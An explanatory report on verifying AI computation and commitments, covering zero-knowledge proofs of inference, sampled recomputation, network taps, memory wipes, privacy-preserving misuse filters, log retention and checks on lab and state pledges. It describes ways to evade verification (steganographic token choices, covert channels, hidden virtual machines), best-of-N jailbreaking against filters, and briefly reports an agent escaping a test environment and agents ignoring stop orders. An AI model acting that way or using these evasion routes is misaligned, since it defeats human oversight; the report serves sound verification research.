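A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that the model the prover committed to gave a particular answer to a particular question. The prover saves the intermediate results of every layer, commits to them too, and computes the proof from them. The verifier needs only the proof, the commitments, the question and the answer.

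The verifier doesn't have to repeat billions of multiplications, because checking a result can be much easier than computing it. Suppose the prover says that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, gives C. Computing C in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

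This takes 3n² multiplications, which for n = 5,000 is 75 million instead of 125 billion. The prover had to fix C before learning r, so if the verifier draws r from a large enough range, a C with even one wrong entry is extremely unlikely to pass. Proof systems for AI use a more elaborate random test called sumcheck, which works on committed numbers, so the verifier never sees the weights. For steps that aren't simple sums or products, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each result matches a public table of correct values.

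These proofs use whole numbers, whereas GPUs normally calculate with rounded fractions, so the prover proves what a converted copy of the model would output. The conversion barely affects the accuracy of large models, but the copy's output may not exactly match what the GPU sent to the user.

The prover does nearly all the computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites a 2021 system that needed more than 8 minutes to prove a model's results on 20 images. Later systems handle language models. The table draws on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026).

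| System | What the prover proved | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One run of a model with 81 million weights | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens by a Llama model with 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one A100 GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | The main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The main operations of a model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |
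| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |

Without a proof, an A100 could run zkLLM's 2,048-token pass in well under a second, since the pass needs about 53 trillion operations and the chip can do up to 312 trillion a second. Proving the pass therefore took several thousand times as long as running it would. zkLLMPoT's times are much shorter, but they leave out some of the operations that a complete proof would need. Checking one of its proofs takes less than half a second.

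The proofs can in principle cover much larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The size of its proofs and the time needed to check them stay constant however large the model is, but this doesn't make the proofs quick to produce. Other researchers are trying to reduce the prover's work. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model one layer at a time. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider the overhead of existing systems prohibitive and propose a lighter kind of proof in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

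Even if a proof were free and instant, it would show the woman with the lump in her neck only that the model the provider committed to had answered her. The provider might have committed to a cheaper model than the one it advertised, so somebody also has to establish what the committed model can do.

### Testing a model that stays secret

An auditor could do this by testing the model, but the lab may not want to hand over its weights. The auditor has a secret too, because a lab that saw the test questions early could train its model on them. Liang and colleagues deal with both problems through the order of the steps:

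1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The lab commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The lab runs the model on them and proves the score with a zero-knowledge proof.

The usual score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next token:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … )

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token it had to predict, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. A model that gives high probabilities to the real text has a low loss. The auditor can also measure how well the model refuses harmful requests, or whether its loss differs between texts about two groups of people.

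The computation the proof requires doesn't depend on how long the lab trained the model, because the proof covers only the finished weights. For the same reason, the proof shows how the model performs but not how the lab made it. The lab could also serve customers a different model after the test, unless it proves that its answers come from the same committed weights.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the agreed test inside a TEE instead, so the lab and the auditor don't have to share their secrets with each other. The attestation report identifies the test program. If the program also reports the score and a hash of the weights, users can later match that hash to the model a service has loaded. Running the test this way takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

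The proposal acknowledges that users still depend on the hardware makers. Someone also has to host the machine that runs the test. A lab hosting it could extract a signing key and forge a passing score, while an auditor hosting it could open the machine and take the lab's weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both risks because neither side relies on the other's hardware.

### Repeating a random sample of the work

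Recomputation is simpler than either method. The prover keeps a record of each request, including its input and output, and commits to the whole record. The verifier picks entries at random, and a computer that the verifier trusts reruns them and compares the results with the recorded outputs.

If a fraction f of the entries is false, a single random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. The probability that k checks all miss them is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

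1 − (1 − f)^k

If f = 1% of entries are false and the verifier checks k = 300 entries at random, it catches the prover with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Number of checks | Chance of detection if 1% of entries are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of entries, so a verifier needs about 300 checks to detect a 1% rate of cheating whether the prover handled a million requests or a billion. Checking therefore takes up only a small share of a large service's computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the computation needed to check 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. This would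 give a 96% chance of detecting cheating if 0.1% of the work were misreported. The raw arithmetic would occupy only about three large server processors, though imitating a GPU's exact behaviour would probably require at least ten times as many.

Sampling can also make zero-knowledge proofs practical. Cankaya's system overview gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that serves a model with 13 billion weights, with 100 of the GPUs set aside to make proofs at zkLLM's speed. Those 100 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many proving GPUs for the same confidence, if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

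But if a provider handles a billion requests a day, 0.028% of them is still 280,000. A prover that needs to cheat only once, perhaps to send out a stolen password, will almost certainly escape a random check. The formula also assumes that the prover can't predict which entries the verifier will choose, that checking a false entry always reveals it, and that the record is complete. A prover could pass all 300 checks by leaving its secret training run out of the record.

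### Why repeated runs can differ

Two computers can correctly run the same model on the same question and still get slightly different answers, which complicates comparing the results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

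A GPU adds thousands of numbers at a time in groups, and the grouping depends on the chip and the software version. Even on one chip, the software may change the grouping when it processes more requests together. Different groupings can give slightly different sums, and a tiny difference can be enough to change which token the model picks. After that token, the answers from two runs may have little in common.

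A verifier could accept small differences, but a dishonest prover can use that tolerance to hide messages in the choice between almost equally likely tokens, or to run slightly altered software that also does other work. Statistical tests can limit how much a prover hides this way but can't reduce it to zero.

Cankaya found that most of the differences are predictable. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the following stayed the same:

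- the type of chip
- the exact weights, including how the operator rounded them
- how the chips divided the model among themselves
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the batch size changes while a service runs, so the prover has to log one extra number at each step. The exceptions were some programs for compressed models, in which parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish.

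The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs. In a test on one part of Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A prover that secretly used different software or put extra requests in a batch would often get different rounding errors, so the verifier can use these errors as evidence. So far, the program covers only NVIDIA chips and models that use all their weights for every token, which most leading models don't do.

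Another solution is to run software that always adds numbers in the same order. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 version reduced output by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal losses with its V4 model.

A reader of Cankaya's system overview objected that exact repetition requires every program in a data centre to behave predictably, and that any update might break it. Cankaya pointed to these results, and the reader accepted that the burden was smaller than expected for inference, but not for training. Cankaya's experiments didn't cover training, where common programs more often add numbers in an unpredictable order.

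### What training records can show about data

Training also takes much more computing power to repeat. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposed having a third-party auditor, such as a nonprofit or a rival computing firm, rerun the training while controlling the rounding differences between its chips and the trainer's. The auditor would still need enough computing power for the full rerun.

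A verifier can use less computation by checking only parts of the run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a scheme called proof of learning, in which the developer saves a series of checkpoints, or copies of the weights at different stages, and records which data it used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the listed data and rejects the record if the result differs too much from the next checkpoint. A dishonest developer might try to fake a series of checkpoints that passes this check without training on the declared data.

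Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the broader idea of a proof of training data, which is any procedure a trainer can use to convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. They proposed two defences against false records. In the first, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, so it can't try many seeds until one fits a false record. In the second, the seed also fixes the starting weights, so the trainer can't secretly start from a model already trained on other data.

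The other defence relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well for a short time after training on it. If the record lists an article just before a checkpoint, but that checkpoint predicts it no better than similar articles the model hasn't seen, the trainer probably didn't use it at that point. In experiments, these methods caught all the attacks then known from research on proof of learning.

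Zero-knowledge proofs could protect the developer's secrets in such tests. Liang and colleagues suggest using their method to prove a model's loss on a single text. An unusually low loss is a common sign that the model has memorised the text. A newspaper could test a model on one of its articles this way without seeing the weights. A low loss would support a claim that the model was trained on the article, although the model might have learned the text from quotations on other websites.

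Showing that the newspaper's articles were absent is much harder. A high loss on them proves little, because models forget or never memorise most of their training data. The developer could prove that every declared file went into training, but it might have trained on other files as well. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* gives the example of a developer that trains first on privately collected data and then on the approved data. The verifier could rule this out by checking every step from the beginning, but that amounts to repeating the whole training run.

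Sampling helps less with training than with inference, where rerunning 100 chatbot requests takes almost no compute. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints during training and uses forbidden data in one of the intervals between them. A verifier who reruns 100 random intervals repeats about a tenth of the original training and has about a 10% chance of including that interval.

Proving every step cryptographically is not yet practical for large models. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years, even for that small image network. Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by leaving the training process out of their proof, so the proof does not establish what data the model was trained on.

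Even with a complete and honest record, the verifier could confirm only that no listed file had the same hash as the newspaper's article. A translation or paraphrase would have a different hash. The developer might also have trained on text generated by another company's model that had been trained on the article. Finding such cases would require searching the data, which developers are reluctant to let outsiders see. They may be equally reluctant to share checkpoints, which contain the weights they want to protect.

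### Recording the traffic between distrustful parties

Recomputation works only if the record includes everything the machines did. Cankaya's system overview proposes collecting the record at the network cables rather than relying on the prover to write it. The draft assumes an especially difficult case, in which prover and verifier are rival states, each working with all its own companies. Neither would trust the other's chips. The system works as follows:

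1. Network taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers and hash it. They are simple devices with fixed circuits and no software to attack.
2. Both sides receive the hashes, while the prover alone keeps the traffic.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the matching traffic inside a sealed-off computer room in its own data centre.
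4. At least three sets of computers in that room repeat the work and check whether it obeyed the rules. The prover trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
5. The result leaves the room only if all the computers agree. If nothing is wrong, it need not contain more than the hashes that the verifier picked.

The prover has to make sure that the verifier's tap doesn't send out secrets along with the hashes. It can do so with a fibre splitter, a device made of fused glass strands that divides a light signal into two copies. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope, since it contains no chip that could hide a malicious function. The splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover calculates the same hashes to confirm that the signal contains nothing else. The prover's equipment then retransmits the signal to remove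 any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. The tap gets a copy of the new signal, so the verifier can tell if the prover changed the hashes.

Repeating AI work takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted device supervise them. The device gives a GPU the input but not the answer the prover reported, so a compromised GPU can't copy that answer. The device then compares the GPU's result with the reported answer.

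The draft sets a target for the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors, using parts that manufacturers already sell. Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet, such as a fixed-circuit version of the device that would remove hidden messages from network traffic.

### Gaps in the low-trust proposal

Taps can't monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which sets out a design for the taps, doesn't cover undeclared computing power. When a reader raised this problem with the system overview, Cankaya agreed that it was very important but thought the solutions were more political than technical.

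Inside a monitored building, servers might send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya doesn't expect anyone to stop this completely but aims to keep such channels below a few kilobits a second. At 1 kilobit a second, sending the 54 GB of a 27-billion-weight model would take almost 14 years, but a password or a short description of a new training method would take seconds.

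Training is harder to monitor than inference because the servers exchange far more data. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya explains that a tap can miss traffic that stays at a lower level of the network. The verifier would have to treat a whole training cluster as one unit or sample the very fast links inside it. Cankaya recommends monitoring inference first and relying on tests of finished models until monitoring of training is ready.

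The draft also doesn't settle what happens after a failed check. The prover may have cheated, but a software fault or a cosmic ray could produce the same mismatch. The arrangement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but excusing too many would let the prover blame cheating on faults. Several readers thought this problem would be worse for questions of purpose, such as whether somebody used a permitted model for fraud. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could judge this, but they would raise false alarms, and a prover could wait to cheat until the verifier had learned to ignore them. This seems the most serious objection to the design, because more accurate recomputation wouldn't answer it.

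### Amodo Design's results

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with a statistical form of recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes its failures and successes.

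Amodo's most detailed results concern proving that a server has erased its memory. A server that did undeclared work could store the results until it found a way to send them out. Regular erasure would destroy them. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how a verifier can check this without trusting the server. The verifier sends a random starting number, from which the server calculates enough data to fill its memory. Each value is a hash of its position and some earlier values:

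value at n = hash(n, earlier values linked to n)

The verifier then asks for values at random positions and allows very little time for each reply. A server that kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing values. Amodo's design allows 1 millisecond, enough for the test processor to calculate about 40,900 hashes. Recalculating any value the verifier might request takes at least 65,536 hashes, so the server can't answer in time unless it stored the value.

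Amodo estimates from its tests on H200 hardware that erasing the memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Including the tray's disks would raise this to more than 24 hours, because disks slow down when a computer fills them completely. The firm's test disk was supposed to write 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160. These figures replace earlier ones that left out part of the security requirement. Amodo hopes to keep the memory it can't erase, such as the space for the operating system, below 1 GiB, which is too small for a large model but enough for a great deal of text or code.

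*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a standard for judging this. Its author would be confident that checks on inference could substantially slow secret training only if at least one of three measures were in place: proof that accounts for more than 95% of the servers' computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or recomputation that leaves less than 0.01% of the output's capacity for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype of any of them. Amodo's method would have to become roughly ten times faster to meet the memory-wipe standard, and the operator would have to keep the disks somewhere else.

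## Watching for misuse when the provider cannot read the data

If a provider cannot read its users' requests, its staff cannot check them for fraud, weapons research or computer attacks. This mattered little while private AI clouds handled only short tasks, such as summarising messages, which are of little use to a criminal. But in spring 2026 Meta announced that it was extending WhatsApp's Private Processing to conversations with its AI. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) discuss the consequences for safety and liability, and ask whether the makers of standalone chatbots can and should do the same.

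OpenAI has acknowledged the conflict. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that some of the company's principles clashed, and that an AI account may be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have". The long-term plans for client-side encryption that OpenAI described the same year allowed exceptions. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small team of people might review the most serious, such as a threat to someone's life.

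### Filters inside the protected environment

Google and Meta have published a partial answer, which is to run an automatic filter inside the protected hardware that holds the data. According to Anderson and colleagues, Google's service sends the model's response to servers called AI Safety Modules before returning it to the phone. These servers run in their own hardware enclaves and check that the response fits Google's policies and contains no copyrighted content.

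Meta uses a second language model, called Output Guard, which runs on its own GPU in a separate TEE and checks whether message summaries comply with Meta's standards (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*). Meta also hides the size of the traffic to and from such filters, because a change in size might reveal a filter's decision. A user who asks for something forbidden may get no answer, but Meta should not learn of the request. This protects users whose innocent questions the filter wrongly blocks, but it also lets someone misusing the system rephrase a request and try again.

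### What may leave, and who can check

A service that released only answers would be very hard to repair, so some operational data has to leave. The table shows what data Meta allows to leave, according to the October 2026 version of its white paper.

| What leaves the TEE | Limits |
|---|---|
| Log messages | Only approved types, with error details redacted |
| Counters kept by each program | Numbers only, with no further filtering inside the TEE |
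| Processor and GPU use, temperature and power draw | Limited figures, at intervals that Meta considers safe |
| Web searches | Up to five per prompt, each of at most 100 characters, not linked to the user's identity |

The log filters are part of the software that the hardware measures, so Meta can't loosen them without changing the measurement. The researchers it accepts can look for such a change in the published programs. Users can see the exact web searches in the app. The counters are harder to judge. Meta considers them safe because they contain only numbers and their owners review them, but a count of blocked answers on a nearly idle server could reveal something about the one person using it.

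Google says that its default is to let nothing out. When it needs statistics, it adds random noise to totals so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Outsiders can examine the open-source software that computes these statistics, but they could not examine the safety filter in the same way when the service launched, because Google published only hashes of its server programs.

### Filters whose rules may widen

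A filter scans every message even if no employee reads them, and whoever writes its rules decides what it looks for. A company might begin by blocking help with weapons and later also block criticism of a government that had threatened to ban its app. It might also change what happens after a match, from withholding the answer to alerting an employee. Suppose the woman with the lump in her neck takes her tablet twice by mistake and asks how many would be dangerous. A filter for self-harm could easily flag the question. She would then have to ask a pharmacist if the filter can only withhold answers, but a stranger may read her medical history if it can also send reports.

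Defenders of filters reply that attestation and published rules would expose such a change, because new rules would produce a new hash in the public log. Meta goes further with a scam detector that runs on WhatsApp users' phones. Meta says it publishes every version of the model, including experimental ones, on a public ledger before release and cannot send a special version to one person. It also publishes the weights so that researchers can check that the detector looks only for scams.

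This reply holds only if companies publish enough to show what their filters detect. Meta publishes only hashes of the filters in its private cloud. An outsider can tell that something changed, but not whether the filter now covers criticism of a government, and the software changes so often that a new hash is little warning. Even with the scam detector's weights, researchers can only feed it political messages and see whether it flags them. Publishing the weights also lets scammers test their own messages, which gives companies a legitimate reason to keep filters secret.

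Checking whether a filter can report anyone is easier than checking what it looks for, because data can leave the TEE by only a few routes, and ordinary code controls them. Outside experts could therefore realistically check a promise that a filter may withhold answers but never report users, even if the filter's instructions stayed secret.

### What a filter misses

Safety teams object that filters checking one request at a time miss the most serious misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If a filter wrongly passes 1% of the variations, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is about 95%.

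Anyone who could see all 300 together would notice the attack immediately. Anthropic says that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion also become visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds two more examples, attackers who coordinate across accounts and AI agents that continue after the user has told them to stop.

Private AI clouds make such patterns harder to find, because they deliberately separate requests from identities. 300 attempts by one attacker should look to Apple, Google or Meta much like 300 questions from different people. Limits on how many anonymous tokens each device receives may slow the attacker down without identifying him.

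### Thirty days of logs

Anthropic responded to this problem by keeping more data. From 9 June 2026 it required all prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be retained for 30 days, even for business customers whose agreements had allowed zero retention. Consumer plans did not change, since Anthropic already kept those chats. It said that no employee could read the retained business data by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in some cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it. A tamper-proof log would record each access.

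Many businesses objected, particularly in regulated industries. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which it said would let it keep offering zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies. In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In both systems, software looks for patterns across a customer's stored requests while the customer keeps control of the records.

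| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI with encryption keys that the customer controls | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only its category and severity | The customer |
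| Whether the lab's staff can read flagged text | Approved reviewers can | Only if the customer shares it | The customer can choose fully automated review |

OpenAI makes one exception, keeping images for human review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

Both systems suit a bank that wants to know if a thief has stolen an employee's password. They are less suited to catching a customer that is itself the attacker, since that customer would receive the warning and control the evidence. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity, and could use them to decide whether to act against the account. Neither announcement explains how the software would connect an attack spread over several customers who each keep their own records. The monitoring software has to process readable text, and neither announcement offers attestation,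 so customers must take the company's word for what else happens to that text.

The new systems have been slow to replace the old rule. OpenAI began its rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes zero retention as an option for eligible API customers, so ordinary ChatGPT users gain nothing from the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum retention period for six models, though eligible businesses could use three of them with zero retention for internal work until the new system was ready.

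That temporary waiver suggests that Anthropic can tolerate the risk from businesses it knows, at least for some months, although competition from OpenAI may also have influenced the decision. The case for retention is plausible, but it rests on the labs' own accounts, and in their announcements the labs don't report how many attacks they found only because they had kept the data. The harm to privacy is easier to establish, because a court can order a company that stores conversations for 30 days to keep them longer, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025. Retention also doesn't help the labs detect attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

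### A regulator that sees the program but not the data

So far the provider has done the watching. In June 2026 Gloria Z, a fellow in the technical governance programme at MIRI, argued that a regulator could also use TEEs to monitor AI without reading anyone's data. The essay gives the author's own view, which is not necessarily the institute's. It starts from the fact that a phone using a private AI cloud already checks which program the server runs. A regulator could make the same check on a program with extra duties:

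1. The provider writes a program that passes every request through a safety filter, records how much computing power each run uses, and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log.
2. The hardware signs a report identifying that program.
3. The regulator reviews the program's code, checks the report and reads the log.

The regulator would then know that the filter had examined every request to that program and how much computing power the requests had used, but not what anyone had asked. A second private system could decide what to do about flagged requests under its own rules. Outsiders could use the same method to check that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

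This would give a regulator better evidence than it gets from an ordinary provider, whose filter it usually has to take on trust. But the argument assumes that the hardware's reports are accurate. Gloria Z accepts that this is doubtful in a treaty between states, because the operator has physical access to the chips.

The regulator also has to understand the program, and could miss gaps like the unmeasured settings that Trail of Bits found in Meta's system. AI companies treat much of their software for running models as a trade secret, and the essay leaves open whether anyone can review it properly with parts hidden. According to the essay, commercial demand for private AI should pay for many of the improvements, but companies gain little from making a product that could withstand a hostile state.

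The most difficult assumption is that the log covers everything. An attestation report describes one confidential virtual machine. The operator could start a second one on the same hardware, with a different model and no filter, and the first would have no way to detect it. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that hides 1% of its capacity. MIRI's proposed treaty has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The time needed to reach it in secret is

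10²⁴ / (0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

With 100,000 GPUs, the same 1% would be enough in less than 12 days, so a regulator can safely overlook only a smaller share at larger sites. The essay suggests comparing the log with the building's power use and network traffic, and giving the chips surprise tests, but it lists this among the problems that have no settled design yet.

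### Rules that need content and rules that need totals

How much of this a regulator needs depends on the rule it has to enforce.

| Rule | What the regulator has to establish | Who or what must read users' data |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every large cluster | How many chips there are, and where | Nobody |
| Stay below a limit on training | Total computing power used, and how much of it went on training | Nobody, except in spot checks |
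| Run only approved models | Which weights each machine loaded, and that nothing else ran | Nobody, except in spot checks |
| Filter every request | Which program and rules handled the requests | The filter |
| Give no help with a particular crime | What the requests and answers meant | A filter or a person |
| Stop an attacker who uses many accounts | Which requests belong together, over days or weeks | Software or a person with stored records |

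Rules on computing power mostly fall in the upper half of the table. Training and inference produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, so a regulator may be able to tell from outside which one is running. These measurements don't show what the computation is for, because a question about making a nerve agent takes about as much computing power as a question about chemistry homework.

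Enforcing even a rule about totals sometimes requires the content. A company could hide work by declaring a small job as a large one. To catch this, the regulator would have to rerun a random sample of jobs with their real inputs. Gloria Z suggests rerunning them inside another TEE, which would keep the data and the model private.

Very detailed totals can also reveal content, because the number of operations a processor performs may depend on the data. Researchers have shown that such counts can reveal secrets inside a TEE. According to Meta's white paper, NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore blocks outside access to the GPU's performance counters, which a regulator might otherwise use to measure computing power. The regulator would have to rely on coarser figures such as power draw, or on counts from the attested program itself, which cannot include work done by a second, undeclared program.

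## Commitments between labs, governments and rival states

In 2026, labs and governments began to discuss commitments to limit or slow AI development. Nearly all of these commitments depend on facts that the other parties can't observe. A regulator that suspects a company of breaking a rule can usually demand documents, impose fines or go to court, but labs have none of these powers over one another, and a government has few of them over a rival state.

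### Requests and promises in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it. They warned that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that there are no adequate tools for slowing everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

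AI workers' request that the US help find a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the request came from people who direct the competition as well as from worried staff, but it does not commit any of them to slowing down.

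In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. A few days later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

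On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) is more critical. In its summary of the terms, the government tells the companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

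Governments have promised each other less. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced regular talks with China on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. Neither the talks nor the channel requires verification, because each side decides what to tell the other. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. That promise would need checking, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

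### The facts each commitment depends on

The proposals under discussion involve a handful of basic commitments.

| Commitment | What a verifier has to establish |
|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of computing power | How many operations each run used, at every site that took part, and that nobody split one run into several smaller ones |
| AI work only in declared data centres | Where all the advanced chips are, and that no other site has a large number of them |
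| The model on sale is the one that evaluators tested | Which weights the evaluators tested, and which weights every server loads |
| No model above an agreed level of ability | How capable each model is when it does its best, including models the lab uses only internally |
| A pause in training for a set period | What all the lab's chips were doing between two dates |

The third commitment is the closest to checkable with existing technology, since an attestation report can include a hash of the weights. But two services with identical weights can differ in ability if one gives the model better tools or more time to reason, so a useful commitment would also have to cover tools and reasoning time.

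Labs say they have already done what the table's last row describes. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks in late November. A rival deciding whether to do the same would have to take both companies at their word, because it can't tell from a press release whether a cluster is idle.

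### Checking a published perplexity figure

The most concrete proposal for a limit on ability came from OpenAI. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well successive OpenAI models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that labs use this measure, called perplexity, to agree on common limits, and that they not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs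 kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

A model's loss is the sum of −ln p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability it gave each one. Perplexity uses the average per token:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The average loss is about 0.92 and the perplexity is about 2.5, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Better prediction lowers both numbers. Labs measure them after the model has learned to predict text in pretraining, but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

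OpenAI published the average loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

GPT-4.5, one of these models, has a loss of about 0.876. An outsider can check very little of what that number is supposed to show.

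| What the figure implies | What an outsider can check today |
|---|---|
| The model really gave the text these probabilities | Nothing, since OpenAI has not released the pretrained model |
| The model had not seen the text in training | Nothing, since the text comes from OpenAI's private code |
| The figure is comparable with those for other models | Only whether OpenAI has explained how it adjusted for differences between them |
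| GPT-4.5 as sold was built on the model that OpenAI measured | Nothing |
| OpenAI has no better model that it left out | Nothing, although it did include one unreleased model |

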